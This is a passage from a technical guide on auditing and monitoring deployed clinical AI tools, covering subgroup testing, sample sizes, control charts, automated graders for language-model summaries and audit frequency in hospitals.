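The auditors then collect the materials they need for testing, which Liu and colleagues call artefacts. These include the risk analysis, a description of the training data, the results of earlier evaluations and a set of cases with a reference standard. The training data are a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still perform badly in use. A description of the data is more useful, since it can show which patients the manufacturer had few examples of. Auditors rarely get access to the model's code, but they can learn most of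 what they need by submitting new cases and examining the outputs. Liu and colleagues say manufacturers should make this possible.

Auditors usually start testing by examining the tool's known false positives and false negatives, alongside cases it got right, to see what the errors have in common. In the hip fracture audit, many of the errors involved abnormal bones, such as those deformed by Paget's disease. The auditors then labelled every abnormal hip in the dataset and found that the tool was wrong on 50% of them, compared with 2.5% of all cases. The tool had also missed a fracture that was extremely obvious to a human reader, and such errors matter because clinicians may not expect them.

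In subgroup testing, auditors first choose groups of patients, then compare the tool's performance between them. Some groups are based on basic information such as age, sex or hospital. The specificity of one screening tool for diabetic eye disease ranged from 73% to 92% across ten datasets. Other groups are based on knowledge of the clinical task, and people often have to label them by hand. For example, doctors often treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Liu and colleagues describe a model with an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without. Its overall AUC of 0.87 did not show that it did worst on patients who had not yet been treated, who need it most.

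Auditors should treat a difference between subgroups as a reason to investigate further. If they test 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one difference even when the tool works equally well in all of them.

Adversarial testing means choosing or altering inputs to find out what makes the tool fail. DeGrave and colleagues did this with a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays and found that the position of the patient's shoulders and the markers that show left and right could mislead it.

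In the last step, reflection, the auditors assess the remaining risks, recommend what to do and plan the next audit. They might recommend extra human checks, for instance, or excluding patients with deformed hips. Liu and colleagues' paper proposes the method with worked examples but does not test whether hospitals that follow it harm fewer patients.

### Checks beyond accuracy

An accurate tool may still not benefit patients, so the RCR advises departments to monitor what it calls people, process and product. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care in California organises its monitoring around system integrity, performance and impact.

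| Object of monitoring | What it covers | Possible fault in a pneumothorax tool |
|---|---|---|
| People (RCR) | Whether all users use the tool as intended | Night staff stop looking closely at X-rays without a flag |
| Process (RCR) | Whether the tool receives every relevant image and returns results promptly | X-rays from one mobile machine never reach the tool |
| Product (RCR) | Whether the tool detects findings accurately | The tool misses small pneumothoraces |
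| System integrity (Stanford) | Whether the system runs without errors, including after changes to other hospital software | An update to the image archive stops results from appearing |
| Performance (Stanford) | Whether the tool stays accurate as patients and practice change | False alarms rise after the hospital opens a new ward |
| Impact (Stanford) | Whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients | Alerts are correct, but patients get treatment no sooner |

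The two schemes overlap a good deal, but the RCR's draws more attention to how staff behave, and Stanford's to whether the tool is worth having. Faults in the process can matter as much as faults in the model. If one in ten X-rays never reaches a tool with 90% sensitivity, the tool flags only 81 of every 100 patients with the condition, although a test of the tool alone would still show 90% sensitivity.

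A tool can also perform well without having much effect on care. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford built to run language models on patients' records. One of its automated tasks identifies patients who might be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was 81% positive, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed as suitable got a referral. There may be good reasons for this, such as the patient's own wishes, but auditors who looked only at accuracy would not have known to ask about them.

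Feedback on suggestions is also limited because clinicians comment only on patients the tool picked out, so the feedback cannot show how many suitable patients the tool missed. The simplest way to audit a tool that reads images has the same problem.

### The pneumothorax audit

The RCR gives an example protocol for auditing a tool that detects pneumothorax. The hospital audits the tool first in shadow mode, then again once clinicians can see its output. In the simple version, auditors review every X-ray the tool flagged over a set period. They check whether each flag was right, and whether emergency doctors had spotted the pneumothorax before the radiologist's report arrived. For the in-depth version, they search all the radiologists' reports for mentions of pneumothorax, compare them with the tool's output and ask an expert radiologist to resolve the disagreements.

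Suppose a hospital runs the tool in shadow mode on 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. The tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In the simple audit, the auditors review the 585 flagged X-rays and confirm 90 of them, a positive predictive value of about 15%. They would get the same result if the tool had missed 110 cases instead of 10, which would mean a sensitivity of only 45%. All the missed cases are among the X-rays they did not review. The RCR suggests that hospitals without software to search reports can get "equivalent assurance" on a smaller scale from targeted manual review. This may be true for false alarms, but reviewing only flagged X-rays cannot reveal misses.

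The in-depth audit does much better. Suppose that radiologists, who cannot see the tool's output, report 94 of the 100 cases and raise no false alarms. The tool and the radiologists both find 86 cases, the tool alone finds 4, the radiologists alone find 8, and both miss 2.

The auditors match the reports with the tool's output and find 507 disagreements: 499 X-rays that only the tool flagged and 8 that only the radiologists reported. An expert reviews these and confirms a pneumothorax in 12 of them. With the 86 agreed cases, that makes 98 confirmed cases. The tool flagged 90 of them, so the auditors calculate its sensitivity as 92%. This is slightly too high because they don't know about the last two cases.

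Without the expert, the auditors would have to treat the radiologists' reports as correct, and the 4 cases that only the tool found would count as false alarms. The RCR accepts that auditors may not need full expert review if they only want to spot changes over time, as long as they use the same method each time.

The RCR also defines an enhanced detection rate, the share of cases that radiologists missed and the tool could have caught:

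- Enhanced detection rate = additional true cases that the tool found / all confirmed cases
- In the invented hospital: 4 / 98 ≈ 4%

The hospital could therefore make up to four extra diagnoses from these 10,000 X-rays, but it would also get 495 false alarms. The number of extra diagnoses may be lower because a radiologist can dismiss a correct alert.

Shadow mode also lets the hospital measure the accuracy of its radiologists, who missed at least four cases. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely monitor human accuracy on particular tasks, outside programmes such as UK screening for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease. Without that measurement, a hospital cannot tell whether a tool's error rate is higher or lower than its clinicians'.

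Once the tool is in use, the auditors can compare how often radiologists and emergency doctors detect pneumothorax before and after its introduction. They can no longer calculate the enhanced detection rate in the same way, because the alerts influence the radiologists' reports.

### Finding the cases that the tool missed

Auditors who want to find misses might start by reading a random sample of unflagged X-rays. In the invented hospital, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged X-rays are misses, so a sample of 500 would contain about 0.5 misses on average and have a 58% chance of containing none.

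Finding none is only weak evidence that the tool is safe. The 3/*n* rule from the Utah example, known as the rule of three, gives these limits for the sample:

- Highest plausible miss rate = 3 / 500 = 0.6%
- Highest plausible number of misses = 0.006 × 9,415 ≈ 56
- Lowest plausible sensitivity = 90 / (90 + 56) ≈ 61%

After reading 500 X-rays, the auditors cannot tell a tool that misses one case in ten from one that misses almost four in ten. To show that sensitivity is above 80%, they would need to read about 1,250 unflagged X-rays without finding a miss. But the tool missed 10 cases, so a sample of that size has about a three in four chance of including at least one, and the auditors would then have to read more.

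Searching the reports is much more efficient, because radiologists have already read every X-ray. In the invented hospital, it leads the auditors to 8 of the 10 misses. It works less well if radiologists rely on the tool, or if the search software misclassifies their reports. The RCR notes that some NHS trusts do not yet have such software.

To find cases that both the tool and the radiologists missed, auditors have to link the X-rays to what happened later. A CT scan or chest drain within a few days suggests that the first X-ray may have shown a pneumothorax. An expert then has to review that X-ray, because the lung may have collapsed after it was taken. Auditors can also use incident reports and complaints from staff. Liu and colleagues call these "weak labels" and advise auditors to state their limitations clearly. A small pneumothorax that heals on its own may leave no later record.

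Weighted sampling gets more information from the same number of readings by concentrating on X-rays where a miss is more likely. Suppose the tool gives each X-ray a score, and the 1,000 unflagged X-rays closest to the alert threshold contain 8 of the 10 misses. The auditors read 400 of those and 100 of the remaining 8,415. They can expect to find about three misses, compared with an average of about half a miss if they chose all 500 at random.

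They then have to correct for the uneven sampling. They read 400 of the 1,000 X-rays near the threshold, so each miss found there stands for 2.5 misses. Each miss found in the other group stands for about 84, so finding even one by chance would greatly raise the estimate. The auditors still cannot leave that group out, because tools are sometimes wrong even when their scores are far from the threshold, as when the hip fracture tool missed an obvious fracture.

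If the tool gives no score, auditors need another way to pick out doubtful cases. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) has proposed an Ensemble Monitoring Model that estimates how uncertain a brain-bleed detector's result is for each scan. It is mainly a warning system for clinicians, but auditors could use its estimates to choose scans for review.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) want hospitals to use formal statistical tests that need few labelled cases. They propose separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of accuracy. This is sensible because a hospital's patients can change without the tool getting worse, and auditors need expensive expert labels mainly to test for loss of accuracy.

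### Auditing language-model tools

As with draft notes, no single test result can show whether a summary of a patient's record is right. Auditors therefore need a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging each output.

If a language model always does the same task, auditors can test it much as they would test an image reader. Stanford's team tests each new automated task in ChatEHR on a set of patient records with answers that clinicians have checked. The team repeats the test whenever the underlying language model changes. It also periodically extracts some of the records again to check whether the system has started to retrieve the wrong data.

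ChatEHR also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient's record. Shah and colleagues used software to sort these queries by task. Two clinicians checked 100 of the software's labels and agreed with about 70% of them, so the breakdown is approximate. Summaries were among the most common requests.

The team then took a 10% sample of sessions from September to December 2025, which contained 719 summaries. An automated method split each summary into claims and checked them against the patient's record. On average, a summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted it). Half of the summaries had no more than one such claim. In an earlier pilot, the errors that the team reviewed by hand mostly involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory results, who had done what, and the overall plan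 of care.

These averages do not show how serious the errors were, and a wrong date usually matters less than a wrong dose. The method also checks only what a summary contains, so one that leaves out a penicillin allergy could get a perfect score. Like the unflagged pneumothoraces, omissions do not appear in the tool's output. To find them, a reviewer has to start from the record and list what the summary should have included.

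Duke University Health System includes completeness in the rubric for Scout, its tool for searching and summarising records. Clinicians can save and share a Scout prompt, but they need more evidence for it as more people use it (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*).

| Number of users | Evidence that Duke requires |
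|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks every output |
| About 1–5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases |
| About 6–20 | At least 30 test runs, with safety added to the criteria, and review by a central team |
| All eligible users | Continuing automated fact-checking, consistency checks and grading by a language model |

The early stages use small samples. With five cases, a prompt has to succeed on all five, because four out of five is only 80%. A prompt that works just 55% of the time would still pass about once in 20 attempts. Even 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. By August 2026 clinicians had used 752 saved prompts, and two of those had completed the final stage of approval.

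Different kinds of checking can catch different faults, as two examples from Duke show. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary prompt noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added up the doses wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write about doses could spot the error. The team told the model to copy doses word for word and never calculate them. A month later, testing revealed a rare technical fault that could have let Scout answer without supporting evidence. Software can check for that kind of fault, and Duke now runs two automated tests for it before every release.

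Expert judgment is an imperfect reference standard. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more. Auditors should therefore give reviewers detailed written guidance, have at least two of them rate each case separately, and decide in advance how to settle disagreements.

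### Automated graders

Expert review is slow and expensive, so developers also use automated graders, which are language models that score another model's outputs against a rubric. These graders have known biases towards longer answers and their own outputs. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore prefer a grader from a different model family than the model being scored. They also say that developers need a set of expert-graded cases to check the grader's judgments.

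To check an automated grader, experts can grade a set of outputs without seeing its scores. Auditors then calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity for detecting errors. The overall agreement rate can mislead them, because if 5% of summaries contain a serious error, a grader that passes every summary will agree with the experts 95% of the time. Measuring how often the experts agree with each other also helps, since a grader can't consistently match experts who disagree. Auditors should repeat the check if the clinical tool or the grader changes.

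At Duke, an automated grader does the first round of checking, and a person has to confirm any problem before the team reports it as fact. This review removes false alarms but does not catch errors the grader missed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 bad summaries and 95 good ones. Experts can review those 135 and clear the good ones, but they never see the other 10 bad summaries. Auditors therefore also need to sample the summaries that passed, just as they need to sample unflagged X-rays.

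### Who should audit

Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out audits. The work requires both clinical and computing skills, which medical schools do not usually teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a radiologist with the skills to do it. The RCR wants a named person to take responsibility for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. The IHI also says that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor their tools comprehensively.

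In practice, audits are often much less organised. An interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, found that most of the institutions and research groups it covered used ad hoc methods. One physician described putting a tool into use and checking at some later point whether its results matched the published ones. Hospitals cannot assume that the manufacturer is monitoring the tool for them, since Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

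Complete independence from the manufacturer is impractical because auditors need its help to run test cases and understand the software. But the manufacturer has an interest in a good result, so it should not choose the cases or decide which outputs were wrong. The RCR also tells departments to report adverse incidents directly to the regulator rather than through the manufacturer.

A hospital that builds its own tool has a similar conflict of interest. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation designed and operates Scout, reviews the test results for shared prompts, and wrote the study of its use. Separate security, compliance and clinical oversight bodies at Duke approved Scout before its wide release, which gives some protection. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, call for independent validation of health AI in general.

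Outside auditors, however, may not know how a particular hospital writes its notes or routes its scans, and Duke's dosing error shows how much such knowledge can matter. A reasonable compromise is for local staff to plan the audit and collect the cases, while clinicians who did not build or choose the tool judge those cases without seeing its output. Audits of tools that act without a clinician checking each case need more independence. In the final phase of Utah's prescription pilots, for example, at least some of the reviewers should come from outside both the company and the state office that runs the programme.

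## How often to audit

Most published advice lets hospitals decide how often to audit. The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) tells departments to set the frequency and sample size at their own governance meetings, in proportion to clinical risk and workload. IHI's *AI Monitoring* says hospitals should at least have a defined schedule, but does not suggest one. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which describes language software at a cancer registry in British Columbia, recommends regular audits "such as every six months" and gives no reason for that figure.

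A hospital can judge whether six months is a sensible interval between audits only after working out how many useful cases that period will bring and how large a fault would have to be to show up in them.

### What should set the interval

The more severe an error is, the sooner a hospital needs to notice it. Suppose one patient a day has a pneumothorax and the tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The tool then misses one extra patient every ten days, or about 9 in three months and 37 in a year. That may be too many after three months for a dangerous condition, but the same number of clumsy sentences in draft letters would hardly matter.

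An audit takes longer to produce a result when case volume is low or the condition is rare. Auditors can measure sensitivity only in patients who have the condition, and a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day may see only one pneumothorax among them.

It can also take time to learn whether a tool's prediction was right. A later scan may confirm a pneumothorax within days, but interval cancers can appear at any time before the next screening round, which comes three years later in the UK programme. Even a monthly audit of interval cancers would therefore measure old performance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives death and second cancers as other outcomes that occur long after the prediction.

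The interval between audits depends partly on how fast a tool's performance can change. Regular audits work well for gradual drift, such as drift caused by a slowly ageing population. They protect poorly against software updates, which can change a tool's results the day after an audit.

### How many cases an audit needs

A standard formula gives the number of confirmed cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from a known baseline, p₀, to a lower value, p₁:

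- n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting apparent changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the stated size. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

- n = (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² / 0.1² ≈ 85

At 1% prevalence, collecting 85 confirmed cases takes about 85 days at a hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day and about 14 months at one that takes 20.

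| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 100 X-rays a day | Time at 20 X-rays a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 24 | 24 days | 4 months |
| 90% to 80% | 85 | 85 days | 14 months |
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 10 months | More than 4 years |

These figures make the audit look more reliable than it is, because they treat the 90% baseline as exact. If the baseline comes from an earlier audit of the same size, both results contain random error, so each audit needs about 200 confirmed cases.

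A monthly audit of sensitivity is therefore of little use even at the busier hospital. With about 30 confirmed cases, it would detect a fall to 80% less than half the time. If the tool caught 27 of the 30, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. The hospital can still collect cases every month, but it should pool them with earlier cases before drawing a conclusion.

The disagreement rate needs less time, because every X-ray that both the tool and a radiologist have read counts towards it. The RCR gives an example in which disagreement "for pneumothorax cases" rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which could prompt a targeted review and closer monitoring until staff understand the cause. To compare two measured rates, the formula becomes:

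- n per audit = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
- n per audit = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0736) / 0.05² ≈ 320

The RCR doesn't say whether "cases" means all X-rays that the tool checks for pneumothorax or only patients with a pneumothorax, so a department that adopts the example has to decide this first. If it means all X-rays checked, the busier hospital collects 320 in just over three days and the smaller one in 16 days. If it means only patients with a pneumothorax, the busier hospital needs about 11 months and the smaller one more than four years.

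Small hospitals can find out sooner whether a tool has got worse by pooling their cases. Ten small hospitals with the same tool would together collect 85 confirmed cases in about six weeks. If the tool had got worse at all of them, it would have missed about 8 extra patients in total by then. If each hospital waited for its own 85 cases, the tool would miss about 85 extra patients across the ten hospitals. But pooling can hide a fault that affects only one hospital, so each should still track its own disagreement rate.

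### Calendar, case-count and event-triggered audits

Audits at fixed intervals are easy to schedule and remember. The RCR compares checking an AI tool to the MOT, the roadworthiness test that most British cars undergo every year. But a quarterly audit might include 90 confirmed cases at one hospital and only 18 at another. The two reports would look equally reassuring, even though the second hospital's results would be less certain.

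An audit after a set number of confirmed cases always has the same power to detect a fault, but it can be delayed for years if the condition is rare. A sensible rule adds a time limit, for example an audit after 85 confirmed cases or 12 months, whichever comes first. If the 12 months end first, the report should state how large a fall in performance the audit could have missed.

Neither kind of audit responds to a sudden change such as the mammography software upgrade described earlier, which tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI tool flagged women for recall. According to the RCR, the upgrade changed the contrast and processing of the images, and the tool needed a new alert threshold.

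The case comes from research on past scans from a Scottish screening service, so the extra flags affected no patients. The service upgraded four machines on different dates, and each machine's flag rate jumped when it was upgraded. The monthly rate ranged from 8% to 13% before the upgrades and from 24% to 39% afterwards. The radiologists' recall rate stayed in much the same range, so a change in the women screened is unlikely to explain the jump. With new thresholds, the tool flagged 13% of women, compared with about 5% for the first radiologist to read the scans. The RCR's statement that recalibration brought the rate into line with clinical expectations is therefore generous.

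An annual audit could have found this problem up to a year late. An audit that measured only sensitivity might never have found it, because a tool that flags more women usually catches more cancers too.

Introducing a tool at a new hospital should also trigger an audit. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography tool on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. Researchers then ran the tool at 12 sites, on 9,266 cases, without letting it affect care. These scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the tool needed a new threshold.

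Other triggers include a new scanner, a new version of the tool, a change to the diagnosis codes or forms that feed a risk predictor, and new treatment guidelines. Feng and colleagues suggest that the staff who monitor AI tools join the hospital's mailing lists to hear about changes in advance. The RCR advises departments to ask manufacturers how they announce updates and whether they retest performance afterwards.

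An audit after an update can be quick. As in the RCR's lung-nodule case, the hospital can run the same scans through the old and new versions, and experts need to review only the scans on which the versions disagree. A scanner upgrade is harder to test this way because the hospital usually cannot take every image twice. It can instead compare the flag rate on the first few hundred new images with the rate before the upgrade.

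### Control charts

Some changes come without warning, so a hospital also needs to monitor the tool between audits. Feng and colleagues recommend control charts, which factories developed to monitor production and hospitals already use to monitor care. A control chart separates common-cause variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which suggests something has changed.

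The simplest type of control chart is the Shewhart chart. Staff first measure the normal rate over a stable period. They then calculate how much the rate would vary by chance and draw control limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the normal rate. Each week they plot the new rate and investigate if it falls outside the limits.

Suppose the disagreement rate is normally 3%. At 700 X-rays a week, the limits are about 1.1% and 4.9%. A rise to 8% would almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first week, but a rise to 4% would cross it in only about one week in ten. At 140 X-rays a week, the upper limit is 7.3%, and a rise to 8% would cross it in only slightly more than half of weeks.

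A chart of the flag rate would have revealed the mammography fault almost immediately. If a tool normally flags 11 of 100 mammograms a day, the chart's upper limit for a single day is about 20. After the rate tripled, the tool would flag about 33.

### CUSUM charts

A Shewhart chart judges each week separately, so it is slow to detect a small but lasting change. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score in which small signs of trouble build up. (Another option is the exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent results more weight than old ones.) *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgical outcomes, gives the formula for yes-or-no results. For a tool that normally misses 10% of cases, a chart designed to detect a rise to 20% works as follows:

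1. The score starts at zero.
2. After each miss, it rises by ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.69.
3. After each case the tool detects, it falls by 0.12, because ln(0.8 / 0.9) = −0.12. It never goes below zero.
4. If the score reaches a limit set in advance, the chart signals an alarm.

With the weights rescaled to round numbers, each miss adds 6 points to the score and each detected case subtracts 1. As long as the tool misses one case in ten, the detected cases usually cancel the misses and the score stays low. Six misses in 16 cases would raise the score to at least 26 points.

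The score never goes below zero, so a long period of good performance cannot offset a later decline. Staff can also detect improvements by keeping a second score that works in the opposite direction.

The choice of limit trades false alarms against delay. The table below gives the average number of confirmed cases before an alarm, calculated for the rounded scores.

| Alarm limit | Cases before a false alarm, if sensitivity is still 90% | Cases before an alarm, if sensitivity has fallen to 80% |
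|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 115 | 25 |
| 25 points | 490 | 48 |
| 30 points | 920 | 61 |

At one confirmed case a day, the lowest limit would cause a false alarm about every four months. The highest would cause one about every two and a half years but would take five weeks longer to detect a real fall. A hospital might prefer the lowest limit if a missed case is very dangerous and a false alarm takes only an afternoon to review.

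With a limit of 25, the chart detects the fall after 48 cases on average, while the fixed audit needs 85. The chart is faster partly because its limit allows more false alarms. The 85-case audit would wrongly report a fall about once every 40 audits, or 3,400 cases.

The chart does not solve the small hospital's problem, because the hospital would still need eight months to collect 48 cases. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* also stresses that CUSUM users must allow for large differences in how many patients hospitals treat.

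CUSUM charts also need a reliable baseline. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used four years of birth records to set the normal rate of newborns in poor condition five minutes after birth, then monitored the following year. They kept separate charts for first-time mothers and for women who had given birth before. For an AI tool, the shadow-mode period can provide the baseline, and staff may need to adjust it for age or season.

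A control chart detects change, so a tool that was bad from the start can stay within the chart's limits for years. If the first version of Epic's sepsis model had kept missing two-thirds of cases at Michigan, a chart based on that performance would have shown nothing unusual.

### The cost of repeated testing

The sample-size formulas are for a single test. If the hospital tests a stable tool every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Monitoring ten findings separately would produce about six false alarms a year. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may take the next one less seriously.

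One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 12 tests. Each test then needs about 143 confirmed cases instead of 85 to detect the same fall in sensitivity. Another remedy is to use a method designed for continuous checking, such as CUSUM, and set its alarm limit according to how many false alarms the hospital can handle. Dolin and colleagues also point to newer procedures that control false alarms across many monitors running at once.

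Dolin and colleagues define two tests of performance. The first checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ, which the hospital sets at the smallest drop that matters clinically. The second checks whether performance is below a fixed minimum, so it would catch a tool that was never good enough.

A tolerance prevents alarms about trivial changes, but the test then needs more confirmed cases. If true sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, it takes about 85 confirmed cases to show that it has fallen at all, and about 430 to show, at the same error rates, that it has fallen by more than five points.

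### Monitoring with few or no labels

Labels, or confirmed answers about patients, are expensive and often arrive late, so researchers have looked for ways to detect trouble without them.

One approach is to monitor the inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes how software can turn each image into a list of numbers and measure how far the image lies from the average training image. If the distance is more than three standard deviations from normal, the software flags the image. Flagged images might reveal a new scanner or a batch of badly positioned X-rays.

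Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored inputs, outputs and people's behaviour together. They ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images at two NHS trusts. For each finding, such as a collapsed lung, a CUSUM chart compared the number of flags the tool raised with the number expected for patients of that age and sex. They designed the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a flag, and used 5,000 simulated runs to set limits that gave about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each hospital kept its images and shared only summary results.

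The system flagged a small share of images as unusual, and most of these had quality problems that staff could correct. The tools' outputs stayed stable for most findings. Radiographers and trainee radiologists accepted or rejected the tools' results in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the tools stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues think the rise may reflect growing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead people to reject it. But there were only four readers at each trust, and they may have just got used to the review software.

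The study shows that hospitals can run this kind of monitoring. It does not show how often the system would catch a real fault, because the researchers did not check the tools' accuracy and neither manufacturer updated its tool during the study. Some of the researchers also worked for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

The platform in the study deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them from one trust, so they could report on inputs and outputs only for the other trust. A hospital that audits every quarter has to keep its logs for longer than a quarter. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that logs the input, output, time, software version and clinician's response for every case. Auditors could use such a log to find out exactly when a change began.

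Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model estimates confidence in a commercial tool's reading of each head scan. Five separately built models examine the same scan, and the share that agree with the tool becomes the confidence score. The method needs no access to the tool's code. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested it on 2,919 scans.

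*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the tool found a brain bleed, warnings about low confidence improved accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were. When the tool reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false warnings often outweighed the benefit. This is a serious limit because most scans in ordinary use show no bleed, and any bleed the tool misses will be among the scans it reports as clear.

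The five models also need labelled scans for training, so the method moves the labelling work earlier rather than removing it. Their performance varied by sex, age and race. A hospital could chart average agreement as a sign of drift, but the published results concern individual scans and do not show that such a chart would detect a decline over months.

Label-free monitoring cannot detect concept shift, in which the right answers change while the images and the flag rate still look normal. Dolin and colleagues accept that detecting this, or a loss of accuracy, requires labels. They suggest focusing expert review on the most informative cases, or using substitutes such as billing codes and early outcomes, though these substitutes may be wrong. Their position paper proposes these methods without testing them in a hospital, and it excludes language models.

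Agreement between the tool and clinicians is not a safe substitute for labels either. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined the effects of machine version, breast compression and other settings on AI models and radiologists, and AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that the settings affected both. If a change makes the tool and the radiologist miss the same cancers, they will go on agreeing. Label-free monitoring is therefore best used to decide when to bring an audit forward, and a chart that shows no change is no reason to cancel one.

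For language-model tools, hospitals can rerun a fixed set of checked cases whenever the model or its instructions change, much as Stanford does with ChatEHR. If an automated grader scores the outputs, the grader may have changed too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the grader rescore the fixed cases to check for this. It also recommends that clinicians review fresh cases, because the fixed cases cannot show whether the grader still works on current patients.

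### Cadences for different tools

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied. None of the intervals below comes from a trial that compared audit frequencies. In the table, "evidence" means researchers or hospitals have observed the problem the check is meant to catch. "Arithmetic" means the interval follows from the calculations above, and "judgement" means it is a reasonable starting point that a hospital should adjust.

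| Tool | Between audits | Full audit | Extra audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader for an urgent condition, busy hospital | Weekly flag and disagreement rates (judgement) | After about 85 confirmed cases, roughly every three months (arithmetic) | After an update to the tool, scanner or image processing (evidence) |
| The same tool, small hospital | Weekly or monthly rates, depending on volume (arithmetic) | With pooled cases from several hospitals, or yearly with the limits stated (judgement) | As above (evidence) |
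| Breast screening tool | Daily or weekly flag rate for each machine (evidence) | Yearly for cancers found at screening (judgement), and again when the next screening round is due, three years later in the UK, for interval cancers (follow-up time) | After a mammography upgrade or introduction at a new site (evidence) |
| Risk predictor, such as a sepsis model | Weekly alert rate and share of missing inputs (judgement) | Every 6 to 12 months, including calibration (judgement) | After a change to codes, forms or treatment guidelines (judgement) |
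| Note-drafting or summary tool | Users' error reports, reviewed weekly (judgement) | Monthly sample of fresh outputs, checked against the record or recording (judgement) | Fixed test cases after any change to the model or its instructions (judgement) |
| Tool that acts without prior review | Continuous checks of refusals, referrals and reported harm (judgement) | Monthly sample, plus outcomes for patients whose cases nobody reviewed (judgement) | After any serious harm or extension to new patients or drugs (judgement) |

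## How feedback travels between clinicians and the tool

Clinicians who use a tool every day often notice a fault before the auditors do, but this helps only if they tell someone who can fix it. Unless someone asks, clinicians comment on only about one in a hundred of a tool's outputs. Audit results are useful only if clinicians hear about them and change how they work. Feedback to clinicians usually improves their practice a little.

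Information can travel from clinicians to the people responsible for a tool in five main ways.

| Route | What it records | Who receives it | How the clinician can learn the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override with a reason | The tool's output, the clinician's decision and the reason given | The tool's auditors | A regular summary of overrides and experts' verdicts on them |
| Disagreement log | Cases in which the tool's output and the clinician's report differ | The tool's auditors | Experts' verdicts on the clinician's own cases |
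| Rating in the software | A thumbs up or down, sometimes with a comment | The team that runs the tool | A reply, or a list of recent changes |
| Incident report | An event that harmed a patient or could have done | Patient safety staff | A message when the investigation ends |
| Case-review meeting | A discussion of selected cases | The department | By attending, or from a written summary |

None of these reliably picks up a case in which the tool was wrong and the clinician accepted its output without noticing.

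### Overrides and disagreement logs

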